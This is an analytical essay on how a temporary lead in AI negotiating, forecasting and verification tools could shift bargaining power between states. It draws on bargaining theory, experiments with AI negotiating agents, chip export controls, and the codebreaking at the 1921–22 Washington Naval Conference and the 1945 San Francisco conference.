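A state's war payoff includes its costs, so a lead in AI tools could matter even if nobody's chance of winning changed. Suppose the Leader's AI protects it from most retaliation, so that war would cost it 0.1 now but 0.6 once the Laggard found a way past the protection. Its chance of winning stays at 0.6. In the second period, war would be worth nothing to the Leader, so a Laggard with better advisers could leave it with nothing. The Leader would then need 1.1 in the first period to prefer peace, but only 1 is available, so it attacks.

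Both changes are necessary for a fight in this example. If the Leader kept its bargaining skill, it could still get 0.7 in the second period and would have no reason to fight. If its cost rose only from 0.1 to 0.3, it would need a first-period share of 0.8, which the Laggard could offer.

If each side's cost of war fell to 0.02, the bargaining range for a single period would shrink to between 0.58 and 0.62. Bargaining skill could then win a side little, but a small misjudgement or first-strike advantage could be enough to start a war.

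### When a good deal makes one side stronger

As the previous section noted, conceding a source of strength can itself shift power. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models how bargaining skill can turn into military strength in this way. In each period, state 1 proposes a division of territory, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The territory state 1 held in the previous period determines its chance of winning. The rules give state 1 as much bargaining power as rules can, so the model is a fair picture of a state with much better advisers.

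Fearon compared this with a case in which territory does not affect strength. There, state 1 gains *c*<sub>2</sub>(1 − δ) once and then stops, where *c*<sub>2</sub> is state 2's cost of war and δ is the weight that both sides put on the next period. If state 1's chance of winning instead equals its share of the territory, it gains only *c*<sub>2</sub>(1 − δ)² at a time, because state 2 resists concessions that will weaken it later, but it repeats this gain every period until state 2 no longer exists. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a war would cost state 2 the equivalent of one period's stakes. State 1 then gains a tenth of the territory once if territory does not affect strength. If it does, state 1 gains a hundredth each period, and if it starts with half, it has everything after about fifty periods. War never breaks out, because no single loss is worth fighting over.

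So a lead in skill can become a lead in strength without a fight. Under these rules a temporary lead would do less harm. If the lead lasted ten periods, the Leader would gain a tenth of the territory and ten percentage points in its chance of winning. A Laggard that later had the better advisers could regain both in the same way.

When a side's strength does not simply equal the share it holds, the result depends on how much a small gain in share raises its chance of winning. If the chance rises a lot, the side that starts ahead gradually takes nearly everything. If it rises only a little, the two sides settle at a roughly equal division from almost any starting point. Fearon found that these patterns hold under nearly any bargaining procedure that lets both sides fight in each period, provided the division keeps moving in one direction. Nobody knows which pattern would apply to limits on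 computing. Small concessions would be very dangerous if more computing helped a state build better AI, which then helped it get more computing.

War requires a jump in strength, as an example shows. Suppose the Leader holds half of what is at stake but would win a war with probability 0.7, and any further gain would raise that probability to 0.8. Each side loses one period's stakes by fighting, and δ is still 0.9. Averaged over time, war is worth 0.6 per period to the Leader, so it wants more than its half. War is worth 0.2 to the Laggard, but giving way would be worth only 0.14 because the Leader would use its new strength to demand more, so the Laggard would fight. Without the jump, a small concession would be worth 0.23 to the Laggard, and it would make the concession.

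In the treaty case, better advisers would help the Leader most if they recognised which clauses affect later strength, such as the definition of a large computing centre, but the Laggard's advisers treated those clauses as technical details. A Laggard that knew its advisers were worse might therefore refuse any clause it did not fully understand.

### Does advanced AI undo nuclear deterrence?

How far AI could change war payoffs depends largely on whether the Laggard has nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in his 2025 chapter that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not undo the main effect of these weapons. He uses the term more broadly than usual, for anything from present AI systems to ones far beyond human ability. A nuclear state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, about 7 percent of the population of the United States,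 and thousands fewer warheads, but the United States still cannot safely invade it or make it give up its weapons.

To escape this situation, an AI-enabled state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and no one could rehearse the whole operation. As a rough illustration, if an attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the attack would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys, or by choosing its moves at random, which no AI could predict. Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would probably have only temporary effects, and a state that feared them could isolate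 those systems further from outside networks.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because it would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably as well as weapons that are not missiles. Russia has responded to American missile defence partly by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities.

Fearon says that nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can win. How much each side cares about the issue therefore matters at least as much as its conventional forces, so a Laggard with nuclear weapons should be able to resist coercion over its vital interests even if its rival's AI is far better.

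If Fearon is right, a tool lead over a nuclear Laggard is mostly a lead in bargaining skill. It could still be worth a lot, because very costly wars leave a wide bargaining range. For example, if the Leader has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and each side's costs are 0.4 of the stakes, the Leader could end up with anything from 0.2 of the stakes to all of them. Fearon's auction limits what the Leader can take on vital matters, but the Leader could still gain on the many treaty clauses that are not vital to anyone.

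A Laggard without nuclear weapons is much more exposed, since its security still depends on how its forces compare with its rival's. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects that early users of AI in battle could make similar gains. Even nuclear states might lose territory that matters less to them. He also thinks China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack on Taiwan. In these cases a tool lead could plausibly change the chance of winning by ten percentage points or more, which is roughly the threshold in the 100-month model. Fearon guesses that defenders would benefit more than attackers once several states had the technology, because attacking troops must cross open ground. If so, a Leader planning to use force would have most reason to do so before others caught up.

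### The case for a decisive advantage

Others expect far more from advanced AI. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Leopold Aschenbrenner has claimed, as have Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that a state with sole possession of it might break nuclear deterrence and gain a "decisive strategic advantage". With that advantage, the state could get the outcomes it preferred by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that AI promises to "revolutionize warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons."

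Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, lists four powers that advocates attribute to AGI: military and cyber attacks that other states cannot resist, defences that can stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and information tools that can reprogram a rival's political system. Patell and Guest describe how a small lead might quickly grow very large as better AI helps to build still better AI. A rival could then run out of time to build the decoys and new weapons that Fearon's argument relies on.

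Patell and Guest themselves think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. They cite a forthcoming study by Coates, who concludes that it is unlikely because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. They also think a state would hesitate to do anything drastic with its lead if it were unsure how long the lead would last.

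Fearon has the stronger argument about a planned first strike. A government would have to risk its own cities on an untested plan, and more intelligence does not remove this problem. His case is weaker on timing. He accepts that AI might erode existing nuclear forces before states adapted, and that the race to restore them would itself be dangerous. He also makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear arsenal, and admits he does not know what anyone could do about it.

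This exception matters for bargaining tools because they can be used to persuade. An adviser that helps a diplomat make a good argument affects only the terms of a deal. But if a system could reliably control the other side's officials, its owner could have that side's forces stand down, and bargaining skill would no longer be distinct from war strength. Fearon thinks such power over whole populations is fanciful, and expects AI propaganda to cause distrust and division instead.

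### What the Laggards believe

A Laggard acts on what it thinks a tool lead can do. Mueller argues that expectations about AGI affect stability more than its actual abilities do. If Chinese leaders thought an American system was about to neutralise their missiles, an expert consensus that it could not would help only if the leaders believed it.

Rival states might not distinguish a company's product from a state's power. Patell and Guest cite Jenny Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system had beaten the best players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A rival could see a negotiating assistant sold by an American company the same way. Mueller raises the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

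The 100-month model gives a rough idea of how strong a false belief in a coming shift would have to be to make a Laggard prefer war. Suppose the earlier Laggard, for which war was worth 45, only suspects that a lead will open within a month. If it expects the best terms that the balance of power would allow, peace is worth 35.7 if its suspicion is right and 55.5 if it is wrong, so it prefers war only if it thinks the probability of the shift is above about 53 percent. If it expects the Leader's advisers to push it to its limit, peace is worth 10 less in each case, 25.7 or 45.5, and it prefers war if it thinks the probability is above about 2.5 percent.

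Real cases would fall between these extremes, but the gap between them is large. Bargaining skill removes the generous terms that might have persuaded a Laggard to risk peace despite fearing a power shift, though it does not create that fear. A Leader with a large lead in negotiating advice might therefore need to worry about suspicions that would otherwise be harmless.

Analysts disagree about whether uncertainty is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the main risk is a long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot judge one another's progress and may miscalculate. Patell and Guest think uncertainty can help in some ways. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival, and any of these doubts makes the rival easier to reassure. Both views are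 consistent with the model, where doubt calms a Laggard that would otherwise be sure of disaster and alarms one that would otherwise feel safe.

Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He doubts that the American government could do much to prevent overselling, because companies have strong reasons to make large claims when seeking investment. These companies may also be selling the bargaining tools.

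### Which leads count

A lead in drafting and negotiating advice is the least like a power shift of all the possible leads. It changes the terms of a deal but not the payoffs from war, unless the terms themselves affect future strength. A lead in forecasting is harder to classify. A model that predicts votes in a foreign parliament helps in negotiations. If it also predicted where a rival would send its reserves in a war, the lead would count as a power shift, although the model's owner would have trouble proving that it worked.

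A lead in verification tools may be the kind most likely to count as a shift in power, though it sounds the most peaceful. An AI inspector that can confirm how many mobile launchers a Laggard has might also be able to find them in a war. Vaynman and Volpe warn that monitoring strict enough to verify limits on military AI could reveal weaknesses for a rival to exploit. Decoys and hidden weapons would limit the damage to a nuclear Laggard, but the inspector could amount to a targeting system against a non-nuclear one.

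A lead in the general AI model behind all of these tools should shift power against a non-nuclear Laggard, and against a nuclear one when its vital interests are not at stake. The Leader's rivals would struggle to tell which kind of lead they faced. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could agree to give military AI distinct hardware or safety protocols so that others could recognise it. A Leader could in principle separate its negotiating systems from its military ones in the same way, but the Laggards would need a way to check that it had.

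## How much does a better AI help at the negotiating table?

A lead in negotiating advice moves the terms of a deal within the bargaining range, so its value depends on how far it can move them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the most lifelike test so far, a kind of flea market that the company, which makes the Claude models, ran in December 2025 with 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude briefly interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Everyone had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals with one another on the company's messaging platform, and no human could step in.

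Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned about the two models, and which of the four markets was real, only after answering a survey. They then met and exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, which had produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

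In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus each closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in only five or six deals per run. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gain was about a fifth of the $12 median price, though a few expensive items raised the mean to $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

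Some of this advantage may not come from haggling. The price estimates cover only completed sales, and Anthropic notes that they would be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

### Losses that nobody noticed

The participants with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. In the survey, people rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that neither side had come off worse. Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This sample is too small to show that the difference was undetectable, but it was clearly not obvious.

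A Laggard that cannot see its losses has no reason to resist them, so it would sign, and its government would escape the domestic trouble that visibly poor terms might cause. But once the Laggard had caught up, its new advisers could reread the treaty and work out what it had given away, when it was best placed to demand changes. A Laggard that knew about results like Anthropic's might also stop trusting its own sense of fairness and refuse complicated terms that were reasonable. Governments do have more ways to notice a bad deal than someone selling a bicycle, since lawyers, allies and legislatures all read treaties.

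### When the stronger model gains little

Results are less consistent when AI agents bargain only with each other. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both sides, the buyer got 38 percent of the gains from trade. Giving the buyer the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share by 3 points, to 35 percent. Giving the weaker model to the seller instead lowered the seller's share by 14 points, leaving the buyer with 52 percent.

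*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance when older models negotiated the prices of electronics, cars and houses. Sellers with a weak model earned about 9.5 percent less than sellers with a strong one, while buyers with a weak model paid only about 2 percent more than buyers with a strong one. Neither side in treaty talks is simply a buyer or a seller, so it is hard to say which figure would apply to a Laggard.

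General ability no longer predicted the result when Liang and Xu had the top models of different companies bargain with each other. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the other two companies' models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent. Switching which company's model was the seller moved the split by 7 to 18 points, about as much as swapping the stronger and weaker OpenAI models did. A Leader and a Laggard would probably use models from different companies, so a lead on general tests would not guarantee better bargaining results.

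Patience mattered more than either. The researchers told each agent how much it would lose from delay. In the tests that paired the two OpenAI models, the buyer got about 67 percent when it was patient and the seller was impatient, and about 26 percent in the opposite case. The settings were extreme, because the impatient side lost 60 percent of its payoff with each extra round. Still, the effect is bad for the Leader, because a state whose advantage is about to expire is in a hurry. This could cancel some of what it gains from better advisers.

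Knowing what the other side wants may also help less than it seems. *Design sketches* and similar proposals promise tools that infer a rival's motives. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that AI agents could mostly do this but failed to use what they learned. The better-informed agent often made concessions for little in return. A human negotiator with the same information might do better. Negotiating skill also doesn't make up for a lack of alternatives. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), buyers who faced a monopoly seller did worse whichever model represented them.

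The clearest benefit of a good model was avoiding blunders. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. The equivalent in a treaty would be a deal outside the bargaining range, which the theory assumes no government would sign. If the same pattern holds in diplomacy, a Laggard needs only a decent adviser to avoid the worst mistakes, and the best adviser would add much less.

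### What the gains would be worth in a treaty

Each agent's share of the gains corresponds roughly to a position within the bargaining range. No published study makes this conversion, but it gives a sense of scale. In the treaty case, the range is 0.2 wide. If the Laggard lost between 3 and 14 percent of that range by using a weaker adviser, as in the OpenAI tests, it would lose between about 0.005 and 0.03 of everything at stake. Against a nuclear Laggard, in the earlier example where war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.4, the range is 0.8 wide and the loss would be between about 0.02 and 0.12.

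The same gap in skill is worth four times as much when war would be ruinous, although in the model a skill gap alone gives neither side a reason to fight. The agents also did not fully use their advantages. Theory predicted that a buyer in a weak position would get 13 percent of the gains, but Liang and Xu's buyers got 40 percent. A Leader that relied on such agents would probably not push a rival to its limit.

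### Persuading people

Negotiators also have to change minds, and AI has done this better than experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people online rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, prepared for hours, competed for a £1,000 prize, and shifted opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems shifted them by nearly 5 points more. In another experiment, an AI increased charity donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by over three times as much as professional canvassers did.

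The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion was more closely linked to the number of factual claims than to the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

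Diplomats can take a week to answer a letter and have specialists check it, so much of the advantage of a better AI should disappear between well-staffed delegations. A small delegation would be more exposed. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* says that delegates at climate talks can face more than 100,000 pages of material, often with little support. A rival that could produce unlimited persuasive text would make this worse.

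When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters less if the parties sign quickly, but ratification can take months. The researchers add that experienced negotiators might do better against AI than the people they tested.

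### Why states are different

The stakes in all these experiments were small, and nobody could use force. An agent that did badly lost a few dollars or some imaginary profit. States have time, staff and red lines, and they can walk away and come back next year. Weak agents are careless about such limits. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, many buyers told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions not to, and some then paid more than the list price. A professional diplomat would be unlikely to do that, so the experiments may exaggerate the value of a better adviser. They could also understate it, because a treaty has many more clauses than a bicycle sale, which gives a weaker adviser more chances to miss something.

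There is very little public evidence from diplomacy to help settle this, though classified tests may exist. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened the titles and abstracts of nearly 80,000 papers and found only 12 that tested AI on foreign policy or on close substitutes such as the board game Diplomacy. They point out that bargaining tests usually score one or two things, such as price, and rarely consider whether the terms would last. Governments also pursue several goals at once and hide their preferences, so it is hard to say what counts as winning.

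No published trial seems to have compared trained negotiators with and without AI. The closest experiment is in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026). In it, 800 people recruited online used 15 case documents to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation. Some had no AI, some had an ordinary chatbot, and others had an AI built around the frameworks that professional humanitarian negotiators use, covering, for example, shared ground and red lines. Participants then answered written questions without the AI or the documents.

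People with AI covered more of what a negotiator should consider, and those with the structured versions did better than those with the chatbot. But the structured versions did not help people spot the risks of a package deal, and few users asked the AI to check or challenge its own analysis. The study measured preparation, and nobody had to negotiate. Still, it suggests that how a ministry works with AI could matter, as well as how strong its model is.

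### What diplomats do with AI

Foreign ministries mostly use AI for office work. The American State Department's chat tool reached 62,000 employees within two years, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, an account by TMF, the federal fund that paid for the tool. Staff use it mainly for drafting and research and report saving about two hours a week. In *Leading from the Edge*, Kruchoski (2026), a former State Department official, describes a six-hour event at which diplomats built several tools, including chatbots for negotiation training, but says the tools his article describes are not for high-stakes use.

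The Belfer Center (2025), a policy institute at Harvard, says that AI can already simulate negotiation scenarios and expects foreign services that lag behind to lose influence over the next five years. The loss of influence is a forecast, and nobody has yet shown that a ministry got better terms because of its AI.

Some of the users are small states. In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI in Bonn to organise their priorities and find common ground. Ninety-one percent said they found insights they would otherwise have missed, but this figure comes from the start-up that ran the project. Croatia has a tool that maps relations between 193 countries. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) says it gives small ministries insight that usually only major powers have. A Laggard that could never build a leading model might still gain a lot from using one.

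### How long a gap could last

Nobody seems to have tracked how long a lead in negotiating skill lasts. The six-month lag that Astral Codex Ten gave for general models in forecasting is a rough guide at best. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models as negotiators, suggests that no country has a clear lead. In one setting, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 and the American Claude Opus 4.6 both scored at least 0.75 on its measure of the surplus an agent wins. Another Chinese model, Doubao 2.0 Pro, settled in about half as many rounds and scored 0.55. The Leader could prolong a lead by restricting access to its strongest models.

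Governments can lag much further behind than models do, because officials have to approve and secure a tool and train people to use it. In September 2025, the British foreign ministry was taking part in a pilot of Microsoft Copilot, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025). Nine months later, a minister who was asked about ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok answered that Copilot was the only generative AI tool the ministry had cleared, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026).

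The State Department's rollout required $18.2 million, new rules and a training programme, and took two years, as long as the whole lead in the treaty case. Later upgrades should be quicker because the infrastructure now exists. Even so, the Leader's companies could be well ahead while its diplomats used tools no better than those a Laggard could buy.

Security concerns can also hold back a Laggard. Even if the Leader's companies would sell it their best model, its negotiators would have to type their red lines into a foreign company's system. A cautious government would forbid this, and its negotiators would have to wait for a domestic company to build an equally good model and for their own security officials to approve it.

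## Would the leader lock in terms before rivals catch up?

A Leader with a temporary advantage in negotiating advice would like to sign an agreement that lasts longer than the advantage, because better advice brings a small gain each month the terms hold. Suppose the two sides divide one unit a month for 100 months, and a better adviser moves the split by 0.02 in the Leader's favor, which is within the range that the tests on AI agents suggested. If the lead lasts 24 months, terms that lapse with it are worth an extra 0.48 to the Leader, while terms that hold for all 100 months are worth an extra 2, about four times as much.

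The Leader therefore has good reason to seek lasting terms, as Powell's temporarily strong bargainer does. Whether it secures them depends on what the Laggard can do after catching up, because no court will make the Laggard keep the agreement.

### Which terms outlast a lead

In Powell's basic model, a state is dissatisfied only if it expects more from war than it already holds. Suppose the Leader's advisers secure 0.68 of the stakes for it in the treaty case, leaving the Laggard 0.32. The Laggard then catches up in negotiating skill, but its war payoff is still 0.3. If the Leader's gains are physical holdings such as territory, the Laggard can recover them only by force, and it has no reason to fight because it already holds more than it expects from war. If the gains depend on the Laggard's continued cooperation, the Laggard can stop cooperating, and the Leader must decide whether to fight.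 The Leader expects only 0.5 from war, so the Laggard can push the Leader's share down to almost 0.5.

A lead in strength is harder to lock in. Suppose the Leader signs a deal for a share of 0.75 when its chance of winning a war peaks at 0.7, and war still costs each side 0.1. When that chance falls back to 0.5, the Laggard expects 0.4 from war but holds only 0.25. The Laggard would then fight even if the Leader's share were territory, so the Leader has to give some of it back.

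No study seems to have measured how long different kinds of terms outlast the advantage that won them, but the model suggests a rough order. One-off transfers are the safest, because once a Laggard has handed over money, data or a stock of chips, it has no promise left to break. However, the Leader can take only what the Laggard can hand over at once, and some transfers are easier to reverse than they look. At the London Naval Conference of 1930, the other powers let Japan keep the battlecruiser *Hiei* as a training ship if it removed most of her turrets and armour. Ferris (2015) notes in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* that this allowed Japan to refit her for the Second World War.

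Rules built into technical standards or infrastructure can last because replacing them is expensive and because other countries and companies have adopted them too. Suppose the Leader persuades everyone to use inspection software that slightly favours it, and a Laggard would have to spend 1 unit to build a substitute. If the Laggard loses 0.01 units a month by using the software, it loses 0.76 over the 76 months after it catches up, so it keeps the software. At 0.02 a month it loses 1.52, so it builds its own. A modest advantage can therefore last much longer than a larger one.

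Voting rights in an institution are durable if the holders can block rule changes, because a Laggard that has caught up then needs the Leader's consent to gain more votes. But the Laggard can still found a rival body or ignore the existing one, so the Leader's votes may lose their influence.

Promises about future conduct, such as limits on weapons and computing centres, are the weakest because the Laggard has to keep them month after month. Better inspection helps only in part, because an inspector can report that the Laggard has broken a limit, but the Leader must still decide what it is willing to do about it. A Leader that recognised this would probably ask for fewer limits and more payments.

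### Prolonging the lead with export controls

The Leader could instead try to extend its lead. In the example above, an extra month is worth 0.02, so a year's extension is worth 0.24. That is far less than a treaty that holds, but the Leader can extend its lead without anyone else's agreement.

The United States has tried to do this by restricting China's access to the chips used to train and run AI models. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, Washington imposed sweeping controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later to stop designers from selling chips engineered to fall just below the limits. In December 2025 President Trump changed course and let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed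 in January, including independent testing, checks on buyers, and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers.

China then restricted imports. By May 2026 the United States had approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, but in July an American official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was approving imports case by case and required companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November, with about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

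Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, had argued that limited sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The sales were an attempt at lock-in through infrastructure, since companies that build on Nvidia's chips find it costly to switch. Beijing's response suggests that a Laggard that foresees this dependence may refuse even a product its own companies want.

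The controls also had gaps. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could also legally rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore. A rule that took effect on 19 November closed part of this gap by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The same rule formally dropped an unenforced control on exporting the weights of very advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A rival that had the weights could run the Leader's negotiating tools itself.

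In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three further measures to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, though the measures had not yet become law. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences, the Chip Security Act would require makers to track where their chips are, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that these bills would stop a future president from trading the controls away, and that Republican leaders have a reason to lock in their own terms before Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. This resembles de Figueiredo's finding about parties that expect to lose office.

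The AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for the Leader to exchange its lead for a treaty. Relaxing chip controls is one of the few things a president could offer China in return for lasting terms, and the act would let Congress take that offer back.

Controls on chips probably do less to preserve a lead in negotiating advice than a lead in AI generally. A foreign ministry can run an AI adviser with far less computing than it takes to train a frontier model, and a Chinese model has already scored about as well as an American one in a negotiating test. The strongest objection to the controls, also from the Business Times, is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, a protected home market in which to improve. If so, the controls would lengthen the lead at first and help to end it later. But Beijing's own import limits also protect Huawei, so it is hard to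 say how much of the protection comes from the American controls.

### Reading Japan's telegrams, 1921–22

Twice in the last century, the United States secretly read other delegations' messages while negotiating with them. Both cases resemble a temporary lead in bargaining tools, because codebreaking gave American negotiators more information without making American forces stronger.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States and Britain wanted Japan to accept six tons of battleships and aircraft carriers for every ten of theirs. Japan wanted seven. An American bureau under Herbert Yardley had broken Japan's diplomatic code shortly before, and it deciphered telegrams giving the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept. The American delegation held out, and Japan settled for six.

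The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, credits this outcome to Yardley. Ferris agrees that the decrypts helped force Japan to accept a lower ratio, but thinks Japan might have done so anyway, because Britain and the United States both demanded that ratio from strong positions. The *New York Times* had even guessed Japan's limit. Ferris adds that access to the messages mattered as much as skill. Britain's codebreakers were better than America's and could read Japan's codes, but they could not intercept Tokyo's main instructions, which went directly by cable to its delegation in Washington. An AI adviser could face the same difficulty if a rival kept its negotiating instructions off any network the Leader could reach.

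Naval officers on both sides thought the difference between six and seven might decide a war, so this term could raise later strength. The difference turned out to matter much less. The treaty set ceilings, and the United States was unwilling to pay for all the ships it was allowed. Britain and Japan built more, especially cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. Ferris estimates that the real balance between Britain, the United States and Japan drifted almost to 5-4-3. Japan then had roughly three-quarters of American strength, more than it had asked for in 1921.

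Japan also had its own reasons to sign. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, its delegates said at the start that they wanted to escape a defence burden that was stifling their industry. Ferris adds that Japan scrapped far fewer ships than the others and would have lost a lot of ground in a building race. These reasons probably explain why the ratio outlasted the American advantage. Yardley's bureau contributed nothing to the next naval conference in 1927, and the US government closed it in 1929, but Japan remained bound until the end of 1936.

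The terms did erode in the meantime. At London in 1930, Japan demanded a ratio of seven to ten in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and in practice got almost that. British codebreakers read every delegation's messages, and Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, used them to find terms that both Tokyo and Washington would accept. The British also knew how worried Japan was about money, but they mentioned it only politely, partly because they regarded the ratio as legitimate. They could tell from the messages what Japan would sign but not whether it was complying, and they did not learn that its modern heavy cruisers were about a third heavier than its navy admitted.

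### Exposure and renunciation

In 1931 Yardley published *The American Black Chamber*, which revealed that the United States had read Japan's telegrams. Ferris argues that publicity about the codebreaking, and about Anglo-American pressure on Tokyo in 1930, discredited both naval treaties and the Japanese liberals who had made them. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in 1936 the Second London Naval Conference failed. A historian cited by the U.S. Naval Institute holds that the naval race that followed ended at Pearl Harbor.

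Japan's navy had wanted a 10:7 ratio all along, and its officers were already running a press campaign against the London compromise in 1930, before Yardley's book exposed the codebreaking. The army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 would have strained relations with Britain and the United States in any case. The exposure gave opponents of the treaties a new grievance and made the politicians who had signed them look like dupes. It probably hastened a withdrawal that the navy already wanted, though one case cannot show whether Japan would otherwise have stayed.

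With AI, exposure might not even take a leak, because a Laggard's later advisers could publicise what they found on rereading the treaty.

### San Francisco, 1945

In the spring of 1945, delegates from fifty countries met in San Francisco to write the United Nations Charter. American codebreakers were reading French and Latin American diplomatic messages, and some histories credit them with helping the United States shape the organisation as it wanted. *Cryptanalysis for Peacetime* (Schlesinger, 1995) connects the codebreaking with both the birth and the structure of the United Nations.

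The Charter has lasted far longer than the naval ratio. It gives the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto, and no amendment can take effect unless all five ratify it. Members have enlarged the council only once, in the 1960s, when they added seats without a veto. Britain and France have kept their permanent seats and vetoes through decades of relative decline, much as we would expect from the reasoning about voting rights.

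It is hard to credit the decrypts with this. The United States was the richest state at the conference and was paying for much of the war, so smaller countries had reasons to give way whether or not it read their cables. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had also settled the main voting rule at Yalta in February, before the conference opened. At most, the codebreaking could have helped American delegates defend that rule and win other points.

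The veto also survived partly because the great powers shared it. The Soviet Union had the same right as the United States and used it often, so the main rival did not want to abolish it. A Leader that wanted its voting rights to last might have to give the strongest Laggards the same rights, reducing its advantage over them. Exposure did little harm in this case. By the time Schlesinger's article appeared, fifty years later, governments had long-standing interests in the Charter, and none has left the organisation over the exposure.

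### The case against locking in

A state should lock in terms only if it correctly expects its position to decline, and the United States seems to have misjudged this in 1922. According to Ferris, the weakest of the three navies gained the most from the treaty because a freeze suited it better than a building race. A Leader in AI would have the same trouble predicting its future position, and a treaty signed in a hurry could limit it just as it was about to pull further ahead.

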